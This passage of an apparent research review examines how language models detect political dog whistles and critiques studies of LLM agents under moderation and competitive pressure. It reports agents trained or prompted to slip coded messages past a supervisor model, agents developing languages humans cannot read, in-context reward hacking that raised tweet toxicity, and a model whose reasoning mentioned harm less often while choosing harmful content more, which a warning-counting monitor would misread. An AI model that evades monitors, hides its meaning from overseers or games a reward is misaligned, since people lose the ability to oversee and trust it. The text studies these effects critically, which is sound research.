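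The next task is to tell coded uses of a phrase from literal ones. Kruk, Marchini and colleagues (2024), in *Silent Signals, Loud Impact*, searched Reddit and congressional records for terms from the glossary and found about seven million passages. They sampled 100,000, gave OpenAI's GPT-4 each term's coded meaning, and asked it three times which passages used the term that way. They kept only the consistent answers, which left 16,550 examples of 298 dog whistles, about 80% of them from Reddit. When they checked 400 by hand, 85.3% were correct. The figure rises to 89.4% when it includes terms that were coded but had a different meaning from the glossary's.

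Most of the remaining errors involved what Kruk and colleagues call referential speech, in which a speaker invokes the coded meaning without intending to attack the group. In one example, a congresswoman warned that a campaign against terrorism could turn into a war against Islam, and GPT-4 flagged her criticism of prejudice as prejudice.

Kruk and colleagues also compared models with people on 100 sentences, half of which contained a dog whistle.

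| Task | Crowdworkers | Best model |
|---|---|---|
| Say whether a dog whistle is present | 66.8% | 86.7% |
| Identify it | 49.0% | 75.5% |
| Define it | 47.3% | 73.5% |

Google's Gemini got all three of the best scores, after seeing a few examples. The theory partly predicts the weak human results, since most crowdworkers would be outsiders. The sentences were easier than real posts in one respect, because the researchers kept only those that both annotators agreed on. The sentences also contained far more dog whistles than real posts do. Suppose a detector correctly classifies 87% of coded posts and 87% of all others, and one post in a hundred is coded. Among 10,000 posts, it would flag 87 of the 100 coded ones and 1,287 of the other 9,900, so only about 6% of its flags would be right.

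All of these tests start from known expressions. Sasse, Aguirre and colleagues (2024), in *Making FETCH! Happen*, tried to find unknown ones. They gave each system a fifth of the dog whistles in a collection of posts and asked it to discover the rest. Their measure, F0.5, is a variant of F1 that gives precision (P) more weight than recall (R), so as to spare human reviewers from long lists of false leads:

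F0.5 = 1.25PR / (0.25P + R).

They used three collections: Reddit posts from Kruk and colleagues' dataset, all of which contained a dog whistle; about 300,000 posts from Gab, a platform popular with the far right; and seven million tweets. The best F0.5 scores, out of 100, were 23.29 on Reddit, 5.70 on Gab and 4.63 on Twitter. Older methods, which look for words that appear in similar contexts, never exceeded 5.91.

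The Twitter results show how hard it is to achieve both high precision and high recall. The winning system found two of about 136 terms (1.47% recall), and 10% of its suggestions were correct. Another system, which asked a language model directly for dog whistles, found 60% of the terms, but fewer than 1% of its suggestions were correct. This collection was easier than the real Twitter, because Sasse and colleagues built it so that one tweet in seven contained a known term.

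The systems missed emojis, phrases with common innocent uses, and recent coinages. Several systems first used a hate-speech classifier to discard harmless-looking posts, then searched the rest. On Gab, this left mostly explicit slurs, while a simpler word-similarity method found subtler terms. The benchmark is also unfair to every system because its answer key is the existing glossary, so a genuinely new dog whistle counts as a mistake.

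Sasse and colleagues used small open models, and much stronger ones have appeared since. *"Newspaper Eat" Means "Not Tasty"* (2026) tests how well models detect another kind of coded language, in Chinese consumer reviews. DeepSeek-V3.2 had the best balance of precision and recall. Gemini 2.5 Flash caught the most coded reviews but raised more false alarms, and the small Qwen2.5-7B had the highest precision. GPT-5-mini, also tested, led on none of these measures. The prompts included a definition and examples, and the reviews weren't political, so the results are weak evidence of how well these models would recognise a dog whistle in a campaign speech.

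### What the text leaves out

Better models will not remove every error, because a dog whistle, like toxicity in Berezin and colleagues' account, depends on context and audience as well as wording. If a historian and an activist write the same sentence, a scorer given only the sentence must score both the same. At best it can estimate how often such a sentence is coded. Suppose a phrase is coded in 60% of its uses on an extremist forum and 2% in parliament. A scorer that estimated 31%, halfway between the two, would be off by 29 percentage points in both places.

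*ToxiFrench* (2025), a study of toxicity detection in French, describes how some French internet users refer to people of North African or Middle Eastern descent by the name of a European nationality, partly to get past filters. GPT-4o-mini took a comment containing this code literally and explained it as a price comparison. The paper notes that a human annotator who didn't know the code would probably make the same mistake.

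A long speech gives a model more context than a single sentence, and an operator can add the speaker, the venue and the date. But the context needed to understand a hint may be in a different text. Blackington and Cayton suggest that politicians who mix hints with open endorsements teach their supporters to recognise the hints elsewhere. A supporter who had heard Kaczyński call the crash an assassination would know what a tweet about "the truth" meant, but a classifier given only the tweets would lack the context to interpret it. The codes also change. Kruk and colleagues found Reddit users describing liberals with a term that the glossary lists as anti-Muslim. A group of AI agents under a moderator could likewise develop a code that appears in no glossary.

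### Are the attributions testable?

Critics can object that accusations of dog-whistling are impossible to disprove. Guilty and innocent speakers would both deny the charge, so a denial shows nothing. The absence of explicit language does not clear a speaker either, since dog whistles are meant to avoid it. The Polish study is open to this objection. The passengers were on their way to a ceremony for the victims of Katyń, so a sincere tribute to the passengers would probably also mention Katyń. Counting every such reference as a hint at the conspiracy theory makes the dog-whistle share of the tweets depend on an assumption about what the party meant.

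The people who compile the lists are also outsiders. Mendelsohn and colleagues acknowledge that they belong to almost none of the in-groups and have an adversarial relationship with many of them, and that members have little reason to help, since revealing a code would spoil it. The glossary includes "balance the budget", which many politicians mean literally. *IYKYK* (2025), which tests whether language models can decode extremists' in-group language, has experts judge whether a word belongs to a particular group's vocabulary. This is better than guessing, but the experts are still interpreting other people's speech.

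The lists consist mostly of dog whistles associated with the right. Of the glossary's 340 entries, 270 are labelled racist, transphobic, antisemitic or white supremacist, while eight are labelled "conservative" and three "liberal". Kruk and colleagues and Sasse and colleagues built on the same glossary, so their data have a similar slant, and both case studies concern right-wing politicians or activists. The right may use more dog whistles, but the compilers' sources included wiki pages on the vocabulary of the alt-right and of feminists opposed to transgender rights, so they would have found fewer left-wing codes even if these were equally common. An operator who used the glossary to score two candidates could therefore penalise one side's codes and miss the other's.

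Experiments on hearers offer a way to test an attribution. Researchers can randomly assign people to read a message with the suspected dog whistle or a version with a neutral phrase, then measure their attitudes. If the phrase is coded, it should affect the in-group more than everyone else. The quantity to estimate is

D = (effect on the in-group) − (effect on other hearers).

If support rises by 12 points in the in-group and 2 points among others, D is 10. A value near zero in a large, well-designed experiment would count against the attribution.

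Kruk and colleagues cite experiments by Wetts and Willer (2019) as evidence that dog whistles provoke the prejudices of their target audiences. Wetts and Willer found that responses to racially coded messages depended on the hearers' racial resentment and political ideology. This answers the claim that the second meaning exists only in the minds of critics, but each of the other phrases in a glossary would still need its own test. A positive D also doesn't prove that hearers decoded a message, because somebody who already associates welfare with a racial group might react to any mention of welfare, even an uncoded one.

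The experiments can't show what the speaker intended either, and scholars disagree about whether a dog whistle has to be intentional. Kruk and colleagues report that some philosophers accept unintentional dog whistles, while Wetts and Willer and the legal scholar Ian Haney-López treat intent as essential. The dispute matters less for an extremity score, because stance depends on what the intended audience understands. An operator could test a phrase on voters without settling what the writer meant.

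False accusations also do harm. Mendelsohn and colleagues warn that people use coded language to avoid censorship by authoritarian governments, and that marginalised groups use it to stay safe. A detector that learned to find hidden meanings could expose these people's messages as well.

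## Simulations of coded language under a moderator

Nobody can be certain what a human speaker meant by a suspected dog whistle, but in a simulation researchers assign the hidden meaning themselves. They can then check whether it got past a moderator and whether the intended reader understood it. *Language Evolution for Evading Social Media Regulation via LLM-based Multi-agent Simulation* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes a simulation with two kinds of agent. Participants, run on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, had to convey information that the rules forbade them to discuss. A supervisor, always run on GPT-3.5, checked their messages with a keyword filter and then judged whether the remaining text broke the rules.

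In two of the three scenarios, a violation ended the conversation, and the supervisor told the participants which text had broken the rules and why. The participants kept a log of violations and used it to write themselves advice for the next round. If a conversation ran to its end, the researchers interviewed the participants about what they had understood, and the participants revised their advice on making themselves clear. The participants learned only through these notes, without any further training of the models.

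In the simplest scenario, a guessing game, two participants each held a number between 1 and 100 and had to communicate it while the supervisor banned anything related to numbers. Over successive rounds the conversations lasted longer and the guesses became more accurate. GPT-4 needed seven rounds to reach the conversation length that GPT-3.5 reached in 17.

The accuracy figures are weaker evidence of understanding than they look. Participants guessed two numbers, 58 and 32, and were more accurate on 58, which Cai and colleagues attribute to its being near the middle of the range. A participant that understood nothing and guessed 50 would have missed 58 by only 8, and 32 by 18.

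In the second scenario, a buyer and a seller arranged an illegal pet sale. The buyer had to indicate which of three animals it wanted, and the seller had to convey a time, a place and a contact person. GPT-4 avoided detection fairly reliably after about 10 rounds and GPT-3.5 after about 25. In most rounds, the agents conveyed none of the four facts, all four, or only the seller's three. The supervisor was looking for talk of pet trading, so the meeting details carried little risk and the seller had less to disguise.

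In the third scenario, the closest to politics, four agents with assigned stances discussed releasing treated nuclear wastewater into the ocean. The supervisor deleted offending posts instead of ending the discussion, and the group had to get ten replies through. GPT-4 needed 27 attempts in the first round, and GPT-3.5 needed 102. After ten rounds, they averaged 11.68 and 26.68. GPT-4 and several of the researchers then read the discussions, judged which stance each agent held, and compared their answers with the assigned stances. Both models had substantial room for improvement on this measure.

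An agent can get past a supervisor by writing so vaguely that readers can't tell what it thinks. If stance is what the intended audience understands, such an agent hasn't evaded the score, because the supervisor has kept its extreme position from reaching anybody, as intended. Counting undetected posts would not distinguish this agent from one whose readers understood every word.

GPT-4 also had an advantage because its supervisor was a weaker model. The results might have been quite different with GPT-4 in both roles, and much stronger models have since replaced the two used here.

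### Accuracy that rises with survival

*Simulation of Language Evolution under Regulated Social Media Platforms* (Cai, Ishimizu and colleagues, 2025), a successor study, added a genetic algorithm, which produces new strategies by combining and varying the more successful old ones. Two participants faced a supervisor that did not change. The study tested four models and ran 15 trials of 50 rounds. As the rounds went on, the participants again kept their conversations going for longer and conveyed information more accurately, though with some dips. They rarely used specialised code words.

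The two improvements are linked because an interrupted round counts as zero accuracy. Suppose the participants complete 40% of their conversations at first and 80% later, and always convey 60% of the information in the conversations they complete. The reported accuracy would double from 24% to 48%, although they had become no better at conveying information. The 2024 guessing game scored failed rounds the same way. A researcher would also have to report accuracy among completed conversations to separate the two skills.

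Cai and colleagues also had 40 people rate the simulation's output but ran no significance tests, so it is hard to know how many of the smaller rises and dips were noise.

### Ability and tendency

In both studies, the researchers told the participants to get information past the supervisor. The results show that language models can do this when asked. They are not evidence that a model will start to disguise its meaning when its instructions don't mention disguise, and they can't show how often a penalty would produce this behaviour.

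The 2024 participants also had more help than a penalised campaign writer would get. Their supervisor explained each violation, whereas the campaign writer receives one score for a whole speech. In the guessing game, the receiving agent knew the conversation contained a hidden number and was looking for it, while most voters don't read a speech looking for a hidden message.

More recent work shows models departing from ordinary language even when they have no moderator to avoid. In *GlossoGen* (Stengel-Eskin, Sander and colleagues, 2026), two agents had to treat a fictional alien patient. One could see the symptoms and the other had the list of treatments, so they had to communicate, and every character they sent used up time. The researchers tested pairs of agents running on GPT 5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7, with a limit of either 2,000 or 150 characters. In some runs, the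 agents could also discuss their performance between rounds without using up time.

The agents kept to English with the generous limit, but with the tight limit and the discussions they often developed languages that people could not understand. The researchers measured this by perplexity, which is higher when a model trained on English is worse at predicting the text. It averaged about 320 in runs with the generous limit and no discussions, and about 1,700 in runs with the tight limit and discussions. Two weaker open models, Qwen3-32B and Llama 3.3 70B, failed to develop a language even under the conditions that favoured it.

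This behaviour is closer to a tendency than anything in the earlier simulations, because the task gave the agents nothing to hide. It was still not spontaneous invention, since the researchers gave the agents a channel for working on their language. The concern for operators is that a limit on message length could make agents' messages unreadable to an extremity scorer even if nobody had penalised extremity. The 2024 participants, by contrast, kept to language that people could follow.

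### Detection and comprehension

A campaign writer can't agree on a code with voters beforehand, so if it uses one, some of them won't understand it. In *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open*, a Stanford University study, Fillies, Robertson and Hancock (2026) tried to measure this loss of understanding. Algospeak is wording that social-media users alter so that automatic moderation misses it but other people still understand it.

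The researchers wrote 20 short English sentences of COVID-19 misinformation, all of which GPT-4o correctly classified as misinformation. GPT-4o then picked out the words that had most influenced its classification, and a researcher altered between one and five of them. Doing this for seven kinds of alteration produced 700 altered sentences (20 × 5 × 7).

Seven language models, from small open ones to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast, performed two tasks. In the detection task, the model said whether a sentence contained misinformation. In the comprehension task, it tried to reconstruct the altered words, and an answer counted as correct if it was more than 95% similar to the original. For each model and kind of alteration, Fillies and colleagues fitted a logistic curve to the success rate in each task:

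success rate = 1 / (1 + e^(k(d − x₀))),

where d is the number of altered words, k is how steeply the curve falls, and x₀ is the number of altered words at which the success rate reaches one half.

The paper examines GPT-4o-mini most closely. With code words, its fitted detection curve crossed one half at about 2.7 words per sentence. Its fitted comprehension curve crossed at 0.85, so a single code word was enough to make recovery of the original words fail more often than not. The comprehension curve was also much steeper, with a k of about 5.5 against 1.5 for detection. When half of the sentences escaped detection, the fitted chance of recovering the original words was practically zero.

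The exact detection threshold for GPT-4o-mini is uncertain, since the paper gives 3.7 in its comparison of all seven models but 2.7 elsewhere. The order of the two thresholds is more robust, because with code words all seven models lost the meaning before they lost the ability to detect misinformation. Comprehension thresholds ranged from 0.5 to about 1.2 words, and detection thresholds from about 1.7 to 3.7. Some other kinds of alteration reversed the order in some models, so the result for code words does not apply to all disguised language.

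### Strangers and insiders

Fillies and colleagues describe the writer's problem as maximising

U(1 − D),

where U is the share of readers who understand the message and D is the probability of detection. With the fitted curves for GPT-4o-mini, this product stays below 4% however many code words a sentence contains. With few code words the sentence is almost always detected, and with more of them hardly anyone understands it. If the readers already knew every code word, U would stay close to 1. The product would then be about 50% at 2.7 code words.

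Coding therefore hurts an agent that wants a wide audience much more than one that addresses a group with shared knowledge. In the campaign writer's reward, V − λS, it reduces the share of votes, V. A coded speech to the whole electorate could easily lower V by more than it lowers the penalty, λS. The same speech might do well on a forum whose members have used its vocabulary for years. An operator who tests coded speeches only on a general audience would miss this difference.

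Experiments with people point the same way, though codes cost human speakers much less. In van der Does, Galesic and colleagues (2022), *Strategic identity signaling in heterogeneous networks*, 481 politically engaged Americans took part in an experiment with real tweets. Some of the tweets signalled political identity openly, and others did so covertly. The researchers estimated that open signals reached 80% of an audience, while covert ones reached 60% of the in-group and 50% of the out-group. They assumed that each like from the in-group earns b and each dislike from the out-group costs c. If d is now the share of the audience in the out-group, covert signals pay better when

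0.3dc > 0.2(1 − d)b.

The left side is the loss from dislikes that covert signals avoid, and the right side is the approval they give up. If a dislike carries as much weight as a like, covert signals do better once the out-group exceeds 40% of the audience. If a dislike carries half as much weight, the break-even point is about 57%. Participants did share more covert tweets when nine of the ten audience members were opposing partisans than when only one was.

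*The Evolution of Covert Signaling* (Smaldino, Flamson and McElreath, 2018) models people who look for partners with similar values. Open signals may do better when people can choose partners freely from a large pool, because they help similar people find each other and avoid poor matches. Covert signals are more useful when people must also work with others who might dislike them.

Shared knowledge can also grow. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues replaced one member of an established pair with a newcomer that had seen earlier messages and the actions that followed, but not the discussions in which the pair had agreed on its language. Newcomers learned the language from this record, even when they were models too weak to invent one. Regular followers of an account might learn its codes similarly, which would make coded language easier to use over time. A moderator with access to the same history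 might learn the codes too.

### Models in place of readers

No people read the altered sentences in the Stanford study, and Fillies and colleagues acknowledge that experiments with human readers are still necessary. Heavy users of a platform may recognise code words that GPT-4o-mini misses, while people who rarely go online may do worse than the model. The 0.85 threshold is therefore an estimate for one model without special background knowledge, and the threshold for human readers could be very different.

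The detection results are also weak because the 700 sentences all came from misinformation, so the experiment measured sensitivity but not specificity. A model that labelled every strange-looking sentence as misinformation would have done very well. This may have happened to some extent, since the three models that recovered code words best (Grok, GPT-4o and Claude) were also the three whose detection failed earliest. Fillies and colleagues suggest that models can flag an odd pattern without recovering its meaning. An operator who used such a model on campaign speeches might catch more codes, but would probably also penalise slang and unfamiliar names.

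COVID-19 misinformation is also easier to judge than political extremity. A model can compare a medical claim with what it learned in training, but it can't determine from facts alone how far a proposed policy lies from the centre. The study did not test political persuasion or hate speech, and a researcher made the alterations rather than an agent trying to win an audience.

The comprehension test measures whether readers can reconstruct the original words, but readers can understand a paraphrase without being able to guess what it replaced. This matters most for polite framing. If a candidate replaces abuse of a minority with a courteous proposal to bar that minority from office, voters will understand the proposal even if none of them could reconstruct the abuse, yet the test would count them all as failures. The measured trade-off is therefore a reason to expect less coded language in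 speeches for a wide audience, but not a reason to expect politely worded extremism to become rarer.

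## Experiments that train models to win an audience

In the moderator simulations, agents disguised their messages because researchers told them to. A model trained on an audience's choices learns, without such an instruction, to write more of whatever the audience chooses. If the audience prefers extreme speeches, training will favour them, and a penalty on extremity would have to counteract that pressure. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, released October 2025, accepted at the machine-learning conference ICML 2026) measures the pressure in three simulated markets, where models write sales pitches, campaign speeches and social-media posts.

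### Training on votes

El and Zou trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, each with about 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). For the elections, they drew 1,024 congressional candidates for training and another 1,024 for testing. Copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o mini played the 20 voters, each with a short persona. The paper's two example personas are film characters, Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz* and an embittered Shakespearean actor from *Galaxy Quest*.

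One method, rejection fine-tuning, trains the model to reproduce the more popular of two speeches per candidate. The other, which El and Zou call text feedback, also trains it to predict the comments in which 20 voters give their reasons before choosing. These comments may show which part of a speech helped or hurt.

Each trained model then competed against its untrained version on the test candidates. Both speeches in a contest were based on the same biography, so voters could reward only differences in emphasis, wording and made-up details. The voters didn't see the biography, so they couldn't tell which details were made up.

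### What the winning speeches contained

OpenAI's GPT-4o judged the messages before and after training. El and Zou call these checks probes, but unlike the probe in Wehner and Fritz's experiment, they use only the text. The election results were as follows.

| Writer | Votes against the untrained version | Populist speeches | Speeches with disinformation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, untrained | – | 26.69% | 5.70% |
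| Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | 52.41% | 30.01% | 6.97% |
| Qwen, text feedback | 53.04% | 29.87% | 7.23% |
| Llama, untrained | – | 23.02% | 5.08% |
| Llama, rejection fine-tuning | 54.16% | 24.45% | 6.41% |
| Llama, text feedback | 54.87% | 24.97% | 6.41% |

Populism rose by up to 3.3 percentage points for Qwen and 2.0 for Llama, relative increases of 12.5% and 8.5%. Disinformation rose by 1.3–1.5 points, a relative increase of 22–27%. The paper's abstract reports the harms as relative increases, listing a 4.9% gain in votes alongside 12.5% more populism and 22.3% more disinformation. However, the vote gain comes from Llama and the other two figures come from a version of Qwen that gained only 2.4 points over an even split.

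Relative figures can make small changes look large. Llama's social-media posts encouraged unsafe behaviour 39.8% more often after text feedback, but this was an increase from 10 posts to 14 on 1,024 test articles. Qwen's 188.6% rise in social-media disinformation is more substantial, from 17 posts to 49.

Some of the election changes are also close to what chance could produce. If the speeches before and after training were independent samples, Qwen's 3.3-point rise in populism would have a standard error of about 2 points. Using the same candidates both times probably makes the real uncertainty smaller. El and Zou averaged three runs of the judge, but this doesn't measure how much the result would vary if they retrained the model.

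The consistency of the populism result is better evidence. Populism rose for both models under both methods. It rose again, by 14–25%, in all four cases when El and Zou replaced the personas with demographic profiles (age, sex, education, income and whether the voter lived in a city). The election disinformation result was less consistent. With the demographic profiles, disinformation changed by between −12% and +8%, averaging zero.

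The share of Llama's social-media posts with disinformation fell instead, from 7.78% to 6.64% with rejection fine-tuning and to 5.53% with text feedback. The trained versions still won 52.8% and 52.4% of the simulated users' choices against the untrained one. Qwen started much lower, at 1.66%, and text feedback raised it to 4.79%, fairly close to Llama's 5.53%. This audience may like posts with some added detail but not too much. If so, training moves a model towards the audience's preferred level, and the direction depends on where the model starts.

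El and Zou report a strong positive correlation between performance and misalignment in eight of ten cases. Each case is one model on one probe, so each correlation rests on at most three points: the untrained model and its two trained versions. Qwen's sales pitches also fit poorly with the idea that models trade alignment for performance. After rejection fine-tuning, misrepresentation rose from 0.91% to 1.43%, but the trained model won only 50.08% of the customers' choices against the untrained one.

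Fine-tuning itself may cause some of the damage. *The Moltbook Files* (2026) trained models on posts from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and on an equal amount of text from Reddit. Truthfulness fell by a similar amount in both cases, as did alignment scores on a set of test questions. El and Zou did not train a comparison group on randomly chosen speeches, so their figures don't distinguish the effect of winning votes from that of further training on campaign speeches.

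### What the judge and the voters can establish

The disinformation judge checks only whether a message adds numbers that its source doesn't contain. In one of El and Zou's examples, a trained model's post about a bombing gave the death toll as 80, when the news article reported at least 78. The judge would also flag a correct figure if it weren't in the source, but it wouldn't flag a false accusation that contained no numbers.

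To validate the probes, El and Zou labeled 20 messages for each one by hand. Their labels matched the judge's on 18 of 20 messages for four probes, including both election probes, and on 16 of 20 for unsafe encouragement. Agreement on 18 of 20 is compatible with a true agreement rate from about 68% to 99%.

Even a good judge can distort the relative figures. According to El and Zou's validation table, the populism judge caught all ten populist messages and wrongly flagged two of the ten others. If those error rates held for every speech, and p were the true share of populist speeches, the judge would report

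p + 0.2(1 − p).

Qwen's reported shares of 26.69% and 30.01% would then correspond to true shares of about 8.4% and 12.5%. The absolute rise would change modestly, from 3.3 to 4.2 percentage points, but the relative rise would change from 12.5% to about 50%. The error rates are based on so few messages that the calculation is mainly a reason to prefer the absolute figures.

These results don't show that the candidates' positions became more extreme. In the paper's main example, the untrained model calls a candidate a defender of the Constitution, while both trained versions have him standing against an assault on it by the "radical progressive left". Naming an enemy may well make the candidate sound more extreme to his supporters, but the judge looked for charged language, and nobody rated the policies. In terms of the campaign model, the experiment suggests that these voters reward overt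 markers, t, but it doesn't measure how much they would reward a more radical stance, e.

El and Zou also tested whether success with simulated audiences carries over to people, but only for sales. They showed 38 participants pairs of product descriptions, one written by Llama before training and one by Llama after training with text feedback. The participants chose the trained model's description in 520 of 925 cases, or 56.2%, close to its 55.9% win rate with simulated customers. El and Zou's significance test understates the uncertainty because it treats the 925 choices as independent, although each participant made about 24 of them and there were only 49 pairs of descriptions.

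Persuading people to buy a product differs from persuading them to change their vote. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) partly fills this gap by testing political persuasion on people. Training with a reward model, which predicts which replies will persuade, raised persuasiveness by 2.32 percentage points and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.22 points. Supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example conversations, raised accuracy by 4.89 points and had no clear effect on persuasiveness. This is evidence that selecting for persuasion can reduce accuracy where ordinary fine-tuning doesn't, in contrast to the result from Moltbook and Reddit. However, these findings concern accuracy and don't show whether real voters reward populism.

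*Moloch's Bargain* used its probes only for measurement. Training rewarded votes, V, and deducted nothing for populism or disinformation, so the writers had no reason to hide either from the judge. The results show the pressure toward populism and disinformation that an extremity penalty would have to overcome. They contain no evidence of score evasion, which would require the score to fall.

When El and Zou tried to fine-tune GPT-4o mini through OpenAI's service, the service rejected the election task as unsafe but accepted the sales and social-media tasks. This filter on customers' training tasks doesn't apply to anyone who trains an open model on their own hardware.

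### Engagement with a toxicity constraint

A model can also adapt to an audience without any training. In 2024, Pan and colleagues gave GPT-4 the job of a Twitter agent that revised its tweets to attract more engagement, and the tweets became more toxic as it went on. They called this in-context reward hacking: the model's parameters stay fixed, but feedback in its prompt leads it to pursue a stand-in goal at the expense of something the user cares about. Wan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *LCO*, describe that result and propose a remedy. They want the agent to choose the action that maximises

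r − e,

where r is its contribution to engagement and e is its harmful side effects. This has the same form as the campaign writer's V − λS with λ set to 1.

The method approximates this with a search. The model first writes a short list of safety rules for the topic, which are added to its instructions. It then writes five tweets, and Perspective API scores their toxicity. The model combines some of the least toxic tweets into two new ones and rewrites some of the most toxic into two more. Finally, GPT-4o is prompted to choose the safest of the nine.

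Wan and colleagues track toxicity with Kendall's rank correlation. For a series of n tweets it is

κ = (C − D) / (n(n − 1)/2),

where C is the number of pairs in which the later tweet is more toxic and D is the number in which it is less toxic. They report the share of series with a κ above zero. If toxicity had no trend, this share would be around 50%. It ignores the size of the change, so a series that creeps from 0.02 to 0.03 counts the same as one that climbs from 0.02 to 0.90.

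They also tested the two parts of the method separately. These are the results for GPT-4.

| Safeguard | Series with rising toxicity |
|---|---|
| None | 76.00% |
| Written rules only | 41.66% |
| Search only | 60.52% |
| Rules and search | 36.73% |

The full method is circular in the way Hartmann and colleagues criticised, because it uses Perspective API both to guide the search and to grade the result. The version with only written rules is less open to this criticism. It never used Perspective API to choose a tweet, so its score is an independent measure of toxicity. The rules also account for most of the improvement. The pattern was similar with GPT-3.5, where the rules reduced the share from 54.54% to 47.36% and the search alone made no real difference.

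A drop in toxicity doesn't show whether the tweets' positions became more moderate. Wan and colleagues mention rephrasing toxic tweets as an example of what their rewriting step does, and a rephrased tweet can promote the same view. GPT-3.5, acting as the audience, rated the tweets as increasingly engaging while their toxicity stayed down, which is equally consistent with more moderate positions and with the same positions worded more politely. GPT-4o was prompted to check for political incitement and social division as well as insults, so it might have rejected some politely worded extremism, but no rating of the finished tweets tests this.

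In a further experiment, Wan and colleagues had four copies of the same model compete over ten rounds. In each round, every copy wrote a tweet, GPT-3.5 picked the most engaging one, and all four started the next round from it. With GPT-4, toxicity rose in 68.88% of series without the safeguard and 26.08% with it. The first figure is lower than the 76.00% for a single GPT-4 agent, so competition did not noticeably worsen the problem. The competition was also mild, since losing agents faced no penalty and could build on the winner's tweet.

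This experiment is still the closest of these to a contest with an extremity constraint. It has rival agents and an audience that rewards engagement, and it was run both with and without the constraint. However, it doesn't train the models or measure stance.

How much engagement an agent loses under a constraint on toxicity depends on whether its toxic posts attract more engagement than its other posts. On Chirper.ai, Hashemi and Macy compared the toxic and non-toxic posts of agents that wrote both. About 80% of these agents received slightly more engagement on their non-toxic posts, while the other 20% received far more on their toxic ones. If those differences reflect the audience's preferences, most agents could be less toxic without losing engagement. The other fifth would lose much of their audience, so they would have the strongest reason to look for wording that keeps it.

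### Competition and penalties without training

An agent that can't learn from a penalty may ignore it. In *MemeEconomy*, Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026) ran a tournament in which ten language models competed for karma, a score based on upvotes. Each round, a model chose a community and one of several ready-made memes about a news event to post there. Harmful memes had about a 30% chance of being removed, and the prompt warned the models of this risk. Harmful memes were the worse choice on average in every event, and nine of the ten models would have earned more without them. The two lowest-ranked models were the ones that chose harmful memes most often.

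Sakib and colleagues conclude that removing harmful memes does not deter models from choosing them. The models chose harmful memes 34.5% of the time after a round without a removal and 63.3% of the time after a removal. But these figures pool models that chose harmful memes at very different rates, from 22% to 92% of rounds, and the models that choose them more often also have more memes removed. Suppose one agent always has a 90% chance of choosing a harmful meme and another always has a 20% chance, and the simulation removes 30% of harmful memes and no others. Neither agent reacts to removals, yet the pooled rate would be 77% after a removal and 51% otherwise. Comparing each model's choices after a removal with its own choices after other rounds would show whether removal had any effect.

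*MemeEconomy* gave its models no way to evade the penalty by rewording a meme, but another of its results is closer to score evasion. In separate runs with one agent at a time, Sakib and colleagues told some agents that they had to reach a financial target to stay in the market. GPT-5.1 then chose harmful memes in 61% of rounds, up from 39%. The researchers used a fixed word list to check whether the model's written reasoning for each harmful choice mentioned harm or risk. The share of harmful choices with such a warning fell from 100% to 43%. Per 100 rounds, harmful choices with a warning therefore fell from about 39 to 26, while all harmful choices rose from 39 to 61. A monitor that counted these warnings would have reported an improvement. Nobody had penalised the models for mentioning harm, so the drop in warnings wasn't a response to monitoring.

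Competition doesn't always push messages towards extremes. In *Market-Bench* (2026), a simulated market, competing agents began with varied sales messages but were writing very similar ones by the fifth step, which the paper calls safe mimicry. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026) compares how each of 12 leading models behaves alone and among competitors, to see whether the pattern that El and Zou found also occurs without training for competitive success. Neither paper replicates *Moloch's Bargain*, because both study agents without that training.

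### The missing experiment

No published study appears to have trained competing writers on an audience's votes while penalising them for extremity, and then measured their stance separately. El and Zou's procedure could do this with a small change. For each candidate, the researchers would keep the draft with the highest V − λS (votes minus a weighted extremity score) instead of the draft with the most votes. The experiment would need at least four groups of writers, all starting from the same model.

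| Group | Draft kept for training | What the group adds |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Any draft, chosen by lot | The effect of fine-tuning alone |
| Votes only | The draft with the most votes | The effect of competition |
| Penalty | The draft with the highest V − λS | The effect of a penalty, at several values of λ |
| Filter | The most popular draft below a score threshold | The effect of a selection filter |

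The main comparison is between the penalty group and the votes-only group. Comparing the penalty group with the untrained model would mix the effect of the penalty with that of competition. If training on votes made speeches more radical and the penalty removed half of that increase, the writer would still look more extreme than at the start, even though the penalty had moderated it.

The writers would also need freedom to moderate their policies. In *Moloch's Bargain*, the biography fixes most of a candidate's programme, and the writer is instructed to stay faithful to it. A penalised writer could therefore change little except its wording, which would bias the experiment towards finding evasion. The researchers could instead let each writer choose from a range of policies on every issue, from mild to radical. They would also need more than two drafts per candidate, because if both drafts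 were radical and angry, the penalty would have no better one to select. Several rounds of training would help too, since Gao and colleagues found that a proxy and the goal it stands for can improve together at first and diverge only later.

The researchers need to measure stance with held-out tests, which play no part in training or selecting the writer. The most direct test is to ask readers from the intended audience, who don't know which group wrote a speech, what the candidate would do in office. Other raters could then place those answers on a scale from moderate to extreme. A language model could rate the same speeches more cheaply, provided that it is neither the model that plays the voters nor the one that supplies the penalty. To keep all these ratings held out, the researchers couldn't use them to choose λ or decide when to stop training.

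If the penalty group has a lower extremity score than the votes-only group, the stance ratings would show how much of the difference is real moderation and how much is evasion. The penalty group's stance could even be more extreme, as the campaign model allows. The vote shares would help explain the result by showing how much of the vote each group gave up for its lower score.

Showing that a stance has not changed takes more data than showing that it has. By standard sample-size formulas, about 400 speeches per group give a good chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations. Showing that any difference is smaller than 0.1 standard deviations would take about 1,700 per group, more than El and Zou's 1,024 test candidates would supply with one speech each. Chance events in a model's training can also affect all of its speeches, so the researchers would need to train several models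 per group and compare results across models.

Computing power is unlikely to be the obstacle. El and Zou report that one training run took one to two hours on a single graphics processor, and that all their experiments together took about 75 hours. Paying people to read the speeches would cost more. With four groups of 1,700 speeches and three readers spending a minute each on every speech, the reading would take 340 hours and cost about $4,100 at the $12 an hour that El and Zou paid their participants.

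The choice of audience could change the result. Simulated voters that all run on one model may share the same stylistic preferences, as El and Zou acknowledge, and a model trained to win their votes could learn to satisfy those preferences without learning anything about elections. The experiment should therefore include some human voters and repeat the comparison with a partisan audience and a mixed one.

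## Experiments that train models directly on a bias or harm score

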